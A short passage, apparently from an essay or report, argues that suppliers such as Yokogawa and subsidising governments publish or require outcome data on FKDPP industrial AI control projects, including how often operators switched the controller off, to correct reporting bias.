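Suppliers could correct much of this bias by publishing figures they already have. Yokogawa must know how many customers have started an FKDPP project since 2023, how many reached closed-loop mode and how many still use it. Governments that subsidise demonstrations, as Japan's did at Yokkaichi, could require companies to register each project in advance and report the outcome after a fixed period, including how often operators switched the controller off.
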